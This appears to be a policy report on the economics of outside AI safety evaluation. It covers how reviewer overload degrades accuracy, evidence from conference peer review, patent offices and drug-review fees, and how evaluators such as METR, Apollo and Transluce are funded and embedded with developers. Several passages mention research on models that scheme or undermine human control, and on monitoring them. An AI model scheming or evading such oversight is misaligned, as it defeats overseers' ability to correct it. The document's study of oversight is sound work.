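Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that an evaluator passes 90% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones. A customer who hears that a model has passed should become 90% confident that it is safe, up from 50%. If the evaluator's noise doubles, it passes roughly 74% of the safe models and 26% of the unsafe ones, and a pass raises the customer's confidence to roughly 74% instead of 90%.

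For the earlier developer, with an initial *c*/*v* of 0.2 and a pass mark of 1, doubling the noise moves the margin from 0.16 to −0.68 if *v* stays fixed, but only to 0.14 if *v* shrinks in proportion. The loss of credibility cancels nearly all of the attraction of a lucky pass. If customers insist on at least 80% confidence, the noisier evaluator's verdict is worthless to them and demand for it collapses.

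This only works if customers can tell that the evaluator has become less reliable. Otherwise, *v* stays the same and developers keep submitting weak models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund published studies of how good audits are, and that policymakers set up an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation. In the model, both measures would make noise visible to customers, so that it could reduce demand.

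### When developers can try in private

A developer might have several evaluators test a model, or have one evaluator test several versions, and publish only the best result. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts give

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The developer stops at the first pass, so it uses 3.4 evaluations on average. With a more accurate evaluator that passes the same model 1% of the time, the developer would have only a 5% chance of getting a pass in five attempts. Noise therefore makes retrying more attractive, and each retry adds to the evaluators' work. Of the arrangements considered here, this one is most like resubmitting rejected papers.

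Hidden attempts also make published results less informative. If safe models pass each test 80% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, a pass on a single attempt should make a customer 80% confident that the model is safe. If the developer may have had five attempts, the customer should be only 60% confident. Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers can heavily influence what evaluators with inside access publish.

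Limiting the number of attempts would save work but wouldn't stop developers from submitting weak models. Zhang and colleagues show that when authors know how good their papers are, capping resubmissions doesn't change which papers are worth submitting. An author willing to submit a paper up to ten times would still submit it if only two attempts were allowed.

All this assumes that evaluators' errors are independent. If they all use the same tests and have the same blind spot, later evaluators will probably reach the same verdict on a model as the first, even if it is wrong.

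### Pay and the supply of evaluators

Bergstrom and Gross argue that wages could break the loop at a journal. For AI evaluators, overload should depend on the load per person, *L*/*N*, where *N* is the number of evaluators. Fifty evaluations could overload ten people but be manageable for a hundred.

Suppose that developers pay a fee *F* for each evaluation, and the evaluator spends all of it on staff at a wage *w*. The fees then pay for *F* × *L*/*w* people, and the load on each is

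*L*/*N* = *w*/*F*

*L* no longer appears on the right-hand side. If demand doubles, income and staff double too, so nobody has to hurry. More requests still mean more total work, but they no longer cause more mistakes, which breaks the loop.

That result holds only if enough qualified people will work at the going wage. Economists measure how the workforce responds to pay with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the workforce grows when wages rise by 1%. Doubling the staff requires twice the wage if the elasticity is 1, but 16 times the wage if it is 0.25. The fee developers pay has to rise by the same factor to keep the load per person steady, and a fee 16 times as high would drive some of them away.

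If the fee stays the same instead, competition for staff uses up part of the extra income, so pay weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it. When requests double at an elasticity of 1, the workforce and the load per person each grow by 41%. At an elasticity of 0.25, the workforce grows by only 15% and the load per person by 74%.

Supply is likely to be less elastic over a few months than over several years, because people need time to train. New staff must also be about as accurate as existing staff, or the average review gets worse even if nobody's workload rises. Brundage and colleagues write that one of the field's most urgent problems is how to add auditors quickly without losing quality, and they propose accreditation with several tiers. Accreditation could help keep standards up, but it might also slow recruitment.

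An evaluator that refuses fees lacks this link between demand and income, however well it pays its staff.

### An overloaded patent office

Patent offices show why salaries alone may not prevent the loop. *Patent Office in Innovation Policy* (Caillaud and Duchêne, 2009 working paper, published in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* in 2011) describes an American office where applications rose from 175,000 a year in 1990 to 380,000 in 2005. The office hired aggressively and its budget grew, but it still fell behind. At the European Patent Office, the time salaried examiners spent on each claim fell from 23.8 hours in 1992 to 11.8 hours in 2001.

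A patent office resembles a safety evaluator in having a standard to apply and no fixed number of patents to hand out. In Caillaud and Duchêne's model, examiners search for earlier inventions that would make a new one obvious. They never reject a good application, but they miss the evidence against a bad one with probability *h*, which grows with the number of applications. If a patent is worth *v* and the application fee is *f*, a firm with an obvious invention applies when

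*h* × *v* ≥ *f*

The model can have two self-sustaining outcomes. Suppose a patent is worth 10, the fee is 3, and 30% of firms have good inventions. Let *h* be 0.1 plus half the share of firms that apply. If only the firms with good inventions apply, *h* is 0.25 and a bad application is worth 2.5 on average, which is less than the fee, so the other firms don't apply. If every firm applies, *h* is 0.6 and a bad application is worth 6 on average, which is more than the fee, so every firm has reason to apply.

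The tipping point in this example comes when 40% of firms apply. A brief surge past that level would give more firms with bad inventions a reason to apply, and eventually every firm would apply, even after the cause of the surge had gone. Caillaud and Duchêne therefore warn that large swings in applications may come from a jump between the two outcomes and have little to do with changes in the cost of research. Bergstrom and Gross's model has only one resting point under ordinary settings, so a surge fades.

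Overload also gives firms less reason to do good research, so they invest less. In the example, a good invention is worth 7 more to a firm than a bad one when only good inventions get patents, but only 4 more when everyone applies.

A higher fee could rule out the bad outcome, but in the example it would have to exceed 6, which would cut the net value of a good invention from 7 to less than 4. Caillaud and Duchêne prefer to add a penalty for rejected applications, which costs good applicants nothing as long as examiners never reject them by mistake. With the fee still at 3, a penalty above 7.5 would keep bad applicants away even from the most overloaded office. Publishing failed evaluations might serve as such a penalty for AI developers.

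How examiners are paid also matters. In an extension of the model, the office can't observe how hard examiners search and can reward them only for the numbers of applications and rejections. If all applications were good, examiners would have nothing to reject and no reward for searching, so they would stop, and bad applications would return. An evaluator of AI models that seldom finds anything wrong could face a similar problem, unless professional pride or planted faults keep its staff alert.

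The model shows that a loop with salaried examiners is possible, but researchers have since disagreed about how badly American patent examination performs. The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, presented evidence from Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman that features of the patent office lead it to grant invalid patents. They propose giving examiners more time, limiting repeat applications, raising examination fees and eliminating fees for issuing patents. By contrast, Matcham's economic model in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* implies that screening works relatively well, largely because examiners are well motivated.

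There are also far more patent applicants than frontier developers. Caillaud and Duchêne assume that no firm considers its own effect on the office's workload, and they think this holds even for large companies. The assumption is less plausible for a developer that could occupy much of an evaluator's staff with a single request. Such a developer might even want to keep the evaluator busy, if hurried staff would be more likely to miss a flaw in its model.

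## Experiments on reviewers' time, accuracy and pay

The overload loop occurs only if reviewers become less accurate as their load grows and pay stays too low to attract more of them. Researchers have tested both conditions on reviewers, but not on people who evaluate AI models. The evidence on accuracy comes from machine-learning conferences and the US patent office, and the evidence on pay comes from scientific journals. US drug regulation also shows what can happen when companies pay for their own reviews.

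### The same papers, judged twice

NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Like journals, it relies on unpaid reviewers, and it accepts roughly a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 its two programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random to measure how much a paper's acceptance depended on who reviewed it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment.

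By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger sample in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), without telling reviewers which papers had been duplicated.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Reviewers | 1,474 | over 8,000 |
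| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 figure slightly understates disagreement, because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement. Huang (2026) leaves them out in *The Review Lottery* and gets 26.6%. On either count, disagreement hardly changed while the conference grew fivefold, which is evidence against the idea that more submissions simply make reviewing noisier.

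Much of the disagreement is probably unrelated to workload. After correcting for reviewers who are habitually harsh or generous, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in scores to personal opinion. Reviewers with a whole week for each paper would still differ about what is interesting. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers involved to explain the split decisions, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. But in some cases one committee missed a serious problem that the other had found, such as an incorrect proof, and that kind of mistake matters most in a safety evaluation.

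### A pool that grew with the pile

The two NeurIPS experiments don't show what happens when reviewers are overloaded, because the workload per reviewer stayed about the same as the conference grew. There were about 1.1 submissions per reviewer in both experiments, and a typical reviewer probably read around four papers each time.

| Conference | Submissions | Listed reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
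|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 1.1 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.1 |
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 0.8 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.6 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 0.9 |

The 2024 and 2025 counts come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which warns that lists of reviewers don't measure hours or expertise. The 2026 counts are for another large machine-learning conference and come from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). Not everyone on a list writes a review. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote its 76,139 reviews that year, or about 4.2 each.

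So the NeurIPS experiments provide little evidence about what happens when each reviewer has more to read. They provide more evidence about the other cause of noisy reviewing that Bergstrom and Gross describe, in which editors run out of their best reviewers and turn to weaker ones. NeurIPS recruited more than five times as many reviewers without a visible loss of consistency, but the field had also grown, so the conference may not have had to lower its standards much to find them.

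Conferences found these reviewers without paying them. Several now ask for a reviewer from among each submission's authors, which ties the supply of reviewing to the demand for it. This partly substitutes for a wage signal. However, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that about a fifth of ICLR 2026 submissions came without such a reviewer, either because no author qualified or because one qualified author covered several papers.

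Growth has since accelerated. Arbuzov and colleagues put NeurIPS submissions at 30,709 in 2026, 42% more than the year before, and expect ICLR 2027 to receive more than 60,000. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, received 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000, about double the previous year's number, but its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members, according to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). To keep its 2026 ratio of reviewers to submissions, ICLR would need about 67,000 reviewers for 60,000 submissions, three times as many reviewers as it listed in 2026.

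ICLR has instead begun to limit submissions. For 2027 it allows at most 20 papers per author and restricts authors who have never published at a major venue. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule for new authors saves only about 4% of reviewing hours. They estimate that NeurIPS used about 184,000 hours of expert time in 2026, at two hours per review, and that three-quarters of that time went to rejected papers.

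Nobody has repeated the two-committee experiment since 2021, so we don't know whether agreement has survived another tripling of submissions.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

The first experiment covered only 166 papers, so the change in disagreement between 2014 and 2021 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. That is still precise enough to rule out a strong link between volume and noise. Suppose that committees' scores follow a bell curve, with noise set to match how closely the committees agreed in 2014. If that noise had grown with the square root of submissions, it would have more than doubled by 2021, and the committees would have disagreed on about a third of the papers, nearly as many as if they had chosen at random.

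A weak link between reviewers' load and the noise in their scores could easily have gone unnoticed. Tang and colleagues' model assumes that noise rises with the eighth power of load, but when they estimated the link from real ICLR scores between 2017 and 2025, noise rose with only about the 0.06 power of submissions. At that rate, a fivefold increase in submissions would make reviews roughly 11% noisier, which would raise disagreement by one to two percentage points in the bell-curve calculation.

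They call their estimate a lower bound, because ICLR raised the average number of reviews per paper from 3.0 to 4.1 over the period, and averaging more reviews hides some of the noise in each. But changes in the scoring scale may have pushed the estimate up. Huang notes that ICLR moved from a ten-point scale to a four-point one in 2020, back to ten points in 2021, and to a six-point one in 2022. In Tang and colleagues' figures, the typical spread between reviewers of the same paper jumps when ICLR adopts the six-point scale, then stays almost flat until 2025, while submissions more than triple.

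Huang fitted a statistical model to 134,912 ICLR reviews from the same nine years and simulated a second committee for each paper. With two reviewers per paper in every year, simulated disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise comes from authors withdrawing more of their weak papers, on which reviewers would mostly have agreed. With the number of reviewers ICLR used, there is no clear trend. The method is rough. When Huang checked it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, both the model and a version with much noisier reviewers matched the real result.

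The ICLR record suggests that a conference can offset noisier reviewers by assigning more of them to each paper, but this takes a growing amount of work. In the simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, increasing full reviews from three to eight raises the acceptance chance of a paper just below the top 3% from 74% to 90%, but takes nearly three times as many hours.

All these studies measure agreement, not accuracy. Two hurried committees that both favoured papers with long reference lists would agree and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence tried to check accuracy by counting the citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good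 ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but conference reviewing has no better one.

The 2014 data also give some evidence on reviewers under time pressure. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviews that arrived before the deadline with late ones, which often came after the organisers had chased the reviewer. The late reviews were about 100 words shorter, slightly less confident and more generous to the paper. Each difference was only around 5%, and people who miss deadlines may differ from punctual reviewers in other ways. The generosity may still matter, because in the overload model a tired reviewer's errors are equally likely to help or hurt the author.

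### Patent examiners with less time

Patent offices provide better evidence on time pressure because they set how long each examiner has. In the United States, an examiner has about 19 hours on average to read an application, search for earlier inventions, and argue with the applicant over objections. Examiners get less time with each promotion because the office expects senior staff to work faster. An examiner at the highest ordinary grade gets about half as long as a junior one for the same kind of application.

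Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Drawing on records of more than a million applications, they compared examiners with themselves before and after promotions, which removes the effect of some examiners being naturally stricter than others. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, raised fewer of the objections that take time to argue, and granted more patents, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as the most junior ones, the office's overall grant rate would fall by more than ten percentage points.

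Promoted examiners also have more experience, and the senior ones can approve applications without a supervisor's signature. But experience builds up gradually, whereas the grant rate moved in steps when examiners were promoted, which suggests that the time allowance caused at least part of the change.

This study gives the clearest support here for the claim that overload reduces accuracy. It also shows that a salary doesn't prevent the problem. The promoted examiners earned more but still became more lenient, because the raise didn't give them more time per application. An office can spend money on hiring more examiners so that each has fewer applications, but paying the same examiners more to work faster doesn't improve accuracy.

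The errors also went mainly in the applicants' favour, as they do in Caillaud and Duchêne's model of an overloaded patent office.

### Paying journal reviewers

Journals have tried paying reviewers in at least three recent studies, which measured the effects on whether people agree to review, how fast they work and how good their reviews are.

| Journal | Payment | Agreement to review | Speed | Quality |
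|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Critical Care Medicine* | $250 per review | 53% with payment, 48% without | About one day faster | No difference found |
| *Journal of Public Economics* | $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | Little or no effect | About eight days faster than with the deadline alone | Little or no effect |
| *Biology Open* | £220 per review | Reviewers signed up in advance | First decisions in 4.6 working days on average, against about 38 days normally | High, but with no randomised comparison |

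The trial at *Critical Care Medicine* (Cotton and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of recruitment. The journal sent 715 invitations and used a fixed rule instead of a random draw to decide which ones offered $250, a design called quasi-randomisation. Acceptance rates differed by five percentage points, which is small enough to be chance in a trial of this size. The gap in completed reviews was larger, at about 50% of invitations with the offer and 42% of those without.

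That is roughly a fifth more reviews from the same number of invitations. For every 100 invitations, the journal pays for 50 reviews, 42 of which it could have had for free, so the eight additional reviews cost about $1,600 each. Paying the same fee for the roughly 92,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2026 would cost $23 million.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor tested ways to speed up reviews in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014). They randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to a six-week deadline, a four-week deadline, a four-week deadline with $100 for meeting it, or a warning that the journal would publish their turnaround times. The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about twelve days, more than the money did. The warning had a smaller effect overall but worked well on tenured professors, who responded less to cash.

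They also checked whether payment destroys goodwill, as Bergstrom and Gross worry it might. When the payments stopped, referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only ever had the four-week deadline. The referees also didn't keep other journals waiting longer. These results are reassuring about a modest bonus for promptness, but they don't show what would happen if a whole field came to expect payment and some journals couldn't afford it.

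Gorelick and Clark's 2025 pilot at *Biology Open* was closer to hiring, because the journal recruited a panel of reviewers in advance and paid them to be available. Editors therefore didn't have to send invitations and wait for replies. The pilot wasn't randomised, and reviewers who volunteer for fast work are probably fast anyway. Much of the gain may have come from having people on call, which an evaluator with permanent staff already has.

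The three trials are much more encouraging about the speed of reviews than about the supply of reviewing. A journal that pays may get its reviews sooner because reviewers put them ahead of other tasks. Payment would break the overload loop only if it increased the total amount of careful reviewing in a field, which a trial at one journal can't measure. None of the trials tested whether paid reviewers are more accurate, beyond assessing the quality of their reports.

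### Fees that come with deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a new drug. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. In return for the fees, it agreed to review deadlines, initially twelve months for most drugs and six months for urgent ones.

The fees at least partly solved the staffing problem, but the deadlines added new pressure. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals had begun to bunch in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious warning.

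Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that they couldn't reproduce the finding with the agency's records, which differed from the study's data on some drugs. Carpenter and colleagues answered that the association remained after they corrected the data. In a larger analysis in 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

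Even if the association is real, haste may not be the cause. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early but argue over a doubtful one until the deadline forces a decision, and that drug might have caused problems however long the review took. The 2012 analysis gives some support to the haste explanation, with evidence from the agency's advisory committees that deadlines may cut short the last stage of deliberation.

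Besides the risk that evaluators will go easy on the companies that pay them, the drug fees carry the risk that companies will pay for speed and the agency will have to promise it. Even if fees keep each reviewer's workload steady as demand grows, reviewers may still run out of time on difficult cases.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The patent study is the closest match because AI evaluators, like patent examiners, are usually salaried and look for flaws that may not be there. If they had half as much time with each model, they would probably miss more dangerous abilities.

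Rushed patent examiners granted more patents, and conference reviewers who were late gave higher scores, so hurried AI evaluators would probably also err in the developer's favour. That would give developers more reason to submit doubtful models, but only if they had been holding such models back.

NeurIPS's experience gives little reason for optimism about AI evaluation. The conference kept its reviewing about as consistent as before by recruiting reviewers as fast as papers arrived. This was possible because anyone who writes a machine-learning paper is at least partly qualified to review one. An AI evaluator can't remain independent if it asks a developer for staff to judge that developer's own model, so it has to recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom could work for the developers instead.

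The journal trials provide little evidence about how many engineers would change careers for a higher salary, although a $250 fee may persuade a doctor to spend an evening on a manuscript. The trials are more relevant to volunteers who test AI systems in their spare time, but even there they suggest that small payments are more reliable at getting work done promptly than at attracting more people.

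Researchers could measure accuracy directly in AI evaluation, unlike in conference reviewing. They could train a model to have a known dangerous ability or hidden fault, give it to several teams with different amounts of time, and count how many teams found the problem. This would show how quickly accuracy falls as workload increases, which the NeurIPS experiments could not, and the result wouldn't depend on two committees having the same taste.

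## Who evaluates frontier models and who pays them

An evaluator needs money to hire more specialists. The main organizations that test frontier models get their funding from donors, taxpayers or clients, and only some take money from the developers. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Evaluator | Kind of body | Staff and pay | Main income | Payment from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
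| METR | Nonprofit | About 35 in summer 2026; up to $503,000 a year | Donations, plus a small European contract | None, but free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Research organisation that also builds a monitoring product | Six people working inside OpenAI | Sought philanthropic grants in 2024 | — |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | — | — | None for its OpenAI pilot, apart from costs |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit specialising in biological risks | — | — | — |
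| AI Security Institute | British government body | — | Taxpayers | None known |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government body | — | Taxpayers | None known |
| Accenture | Consulting company | — | Clients' fees | Yes, from Anthropic |
| EquiStamp | Evaluation company | — | Clients' fees | — |

Some money passes between evaluators. The AI Security Institute is one of the donors that METR lists on its website.

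### High salaries and too few recruits

METR offered salaries of up to $503,000 a year in the summer of 2026 and still couldn't find enough people. Business Insider reported the figure in August, according to a Chinese summary of the article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). It was the top of the advertised range, so most of METR's 35 staff may earn much less.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that a shortage of qualified people limited its growth. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already restricted how many questions the team could study, especially about models' internal reasoning. Governments, companies and religious groups were asking METR for help.

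Money was a bigger problem for METR before it announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR wrote that fundraising constrained its recruiting to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. Even if all 35 staff earned $503,000, the $71 million would cover their salaries for about four years, though METR also has to pay for offices, security and other expenses.

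Barnes's claim that money is no longer the limit is therefore plausible, although how scarce talent is depends on how much an employer can pay. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's salaries are close to those at AI companies but come without stock, which can be a large part of what those companies offer. METR could make up the difference in cash, but paying 35 people $2 million each would use up almost all of the $71 million in a year. METR can afford more staff at its current salaries, but it probably can't outbid the developers.

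So scarce evaluators, unlike volunteer referees, can command high pay, which gives specialists a financial reason to consider evaluation work. A single salary figure doesn't show how fast METR's pay has risen or how many people that pay has attracted. METR's website later listed 27 technical and six operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff, which suggests the organisation has grown only a little since the summer.

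Higher pay does less to help evaluators recruit when developers can match it. If METR and the developers all offer 20% more, hardly anyone changes employer. An evaluator that needs experienced staff within months has to hire most of them from developers or other evaluators, and hiring from other evaluators doesn't increase the total number of people working at evaluators.

Some people do leave AI developers to work for evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. Painter thinks more people would come if governments or the industry set clear rules for outside evaluation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If so, pay is only part of what keeps people away, and a stable career with some official standing might attract specialists who wouldn't move for another $50,000.

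### An evaluator that takes no fees

METR does not accept funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

At the time of the earlier appeal, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to *Why donate?*, METR now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This makes METR more independent, but it also excludes some of the people best able to judge its work and to pay for it.

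AI developers don't fund METR, but they give it free tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This subsidises its work by saving it money it would otherwise have to raise.

METR charges no fee, so each new request takes staff time and brings in no income. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR has placed six people inside Anthropic, about a sixth of its summer staff. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If each company took a team of six, METR would have five people left for everything else, including running the organisation.

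Donors can fill the gap, and in 2026 they gave generously. METR raised $71 million in six months, but that period ended soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and donations might be much lower in a quieter year. METR can protect its staff from overload by declining requests, but some models would then go without an outside check.

Apollo Research has faced similar pressure. In a December 2024 update, it reported that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time and that it was still looking for recurring commitments of at least a million dollars from philanthropists (Apollo Research, 2024). It had also hired five more full-time staff in six months, and its top choices had accepted every offer.

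Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a new three-person office in San Francisco, which Apollo hoped to expand to more than ten people by the end of the year, and plans for another office in Washington. But Apollo had made evaluations its second priority, behind research into whether future models will scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own aims. It reasoned that tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. Other staff were building Watcher, a product that lets companies monitor and block the actions of AI coding agents. An evaluator's total headcount can therefore grow much faster than the number of people available to test a new model.

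### The embedded agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12. Both companies presented their later agreements partly as fulfilling a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

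| Evaluator | Developer | Scale | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | At least $1 billion from each company over five years | Anthropic funds the work directly |
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | None under METR's rule; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | None under METR's rule |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | None; OpenAI covers costs |
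| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | No terms found |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Researchers working on site | No terms found |

Accenture was first, on September 18. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which covers red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to spend $1 billion on building capacity in the field, so the money is not a fee for one evaluation or only for salaries.

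Anthropic announced METR's access in October and named SecureBio as another evaluator. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 give each evaluator a narrower job. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed with OpenAI on another test of the company's internal monitoring. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice if they tried. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

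The company Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI may get valuable help from the arrangement, but people outside the company should treat it as a weaker check than an assessment written for them.

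Developers can influence evaluators in ways other than payment. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. However, it can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce hopes to get broader access in early 2027, after the pilot.

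Under a similar restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The payment terms for Apollo and Goodfire are unclear. OpenAI's general policy is to offer outside assessors compensation, but some decline it, so the two may or may not have been paid.

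### The dispute over developers' money

The main argument for fees is how much money they can bring in. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went on salaries at METR's top rate, it would employ about 400 people for five years, more than eleven times METR's summer staff. Much of the money will go on other things, but even a quarter would pay for a far larger team than METR's. Developers also know they need more evaluation as soon as they build more models, whereas donors may take months to notice.

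Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer the money for evaluation to come from a pooled fund or from government, but is paying Accenture itself because neither source exists yet. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary arrangement, although a five-year plan could easily become permanent.

Accenture raises an extra concern about leniency because it is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture depends less on one client's fees than a small nonprofit would, but a harsh report could damage a business relationship much larger than the evaluation contract.

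On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should keep editorial control. A frontier developer should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay should never depend on their findings.
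2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
4. Developers should not be able to retaliate against evaluators, whose funding should survive unflattering results.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

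Developers may pay evaluators under these conditions. Accenture's use of Claude Code looks like a clear breach of the ban on other significant business, whatever its evaluators eventually report. OpenAI's terms with Transluce give less access than the conditions require. They also prohibit publishing results about internal models, which goes well beyond a temporary redaction. Some signatories work for organisations that might compete with Accenture for this work, which is a reason to check their argument, but the conflict they describe is real.

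Banning payment for particular findings would still leave evaluators under some financial pressure to avoid harsh reports. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year regardless of its findings. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%, the report costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. The fourth condition matters most here because an evaluator with secure funding can afford to lose a client.

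A pooled fund could provide that security while keeping the main advantage of fees, which is that evaluators' income rises with their workload. Each developer might pay according to the number and size of its models, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer couldn't cut off a particular critic's funding. The fund would need to avoid the deadlines that came with American drug-review fees.

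Refusing fees doesn't guarantee independence either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from such work.

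Curi reports a similar complaint about the Hugging Face investigation. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to judging models.

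More staff would help with only part of the problem. A larger METR could do more careful work and assign people with fewer personal ties to Anthropic, but Anthropic could still end its access. Overload makes an evaluator miss things by accident, while friendship, fees and the fear of losing access bias its judgement in the developer's favour even when it has plenty of time.

### Accreditation and the supply of evaluators

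Brundage and colleagues want to increase the supply of auditors by creating a private market of commercial and nonprofit organizations. Their tiered accreditation system would include endorsements for specialties. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a nonprofit similar to the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, and the government would have final approval over its standards.

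For this market, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI also lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for its embedded assessments.

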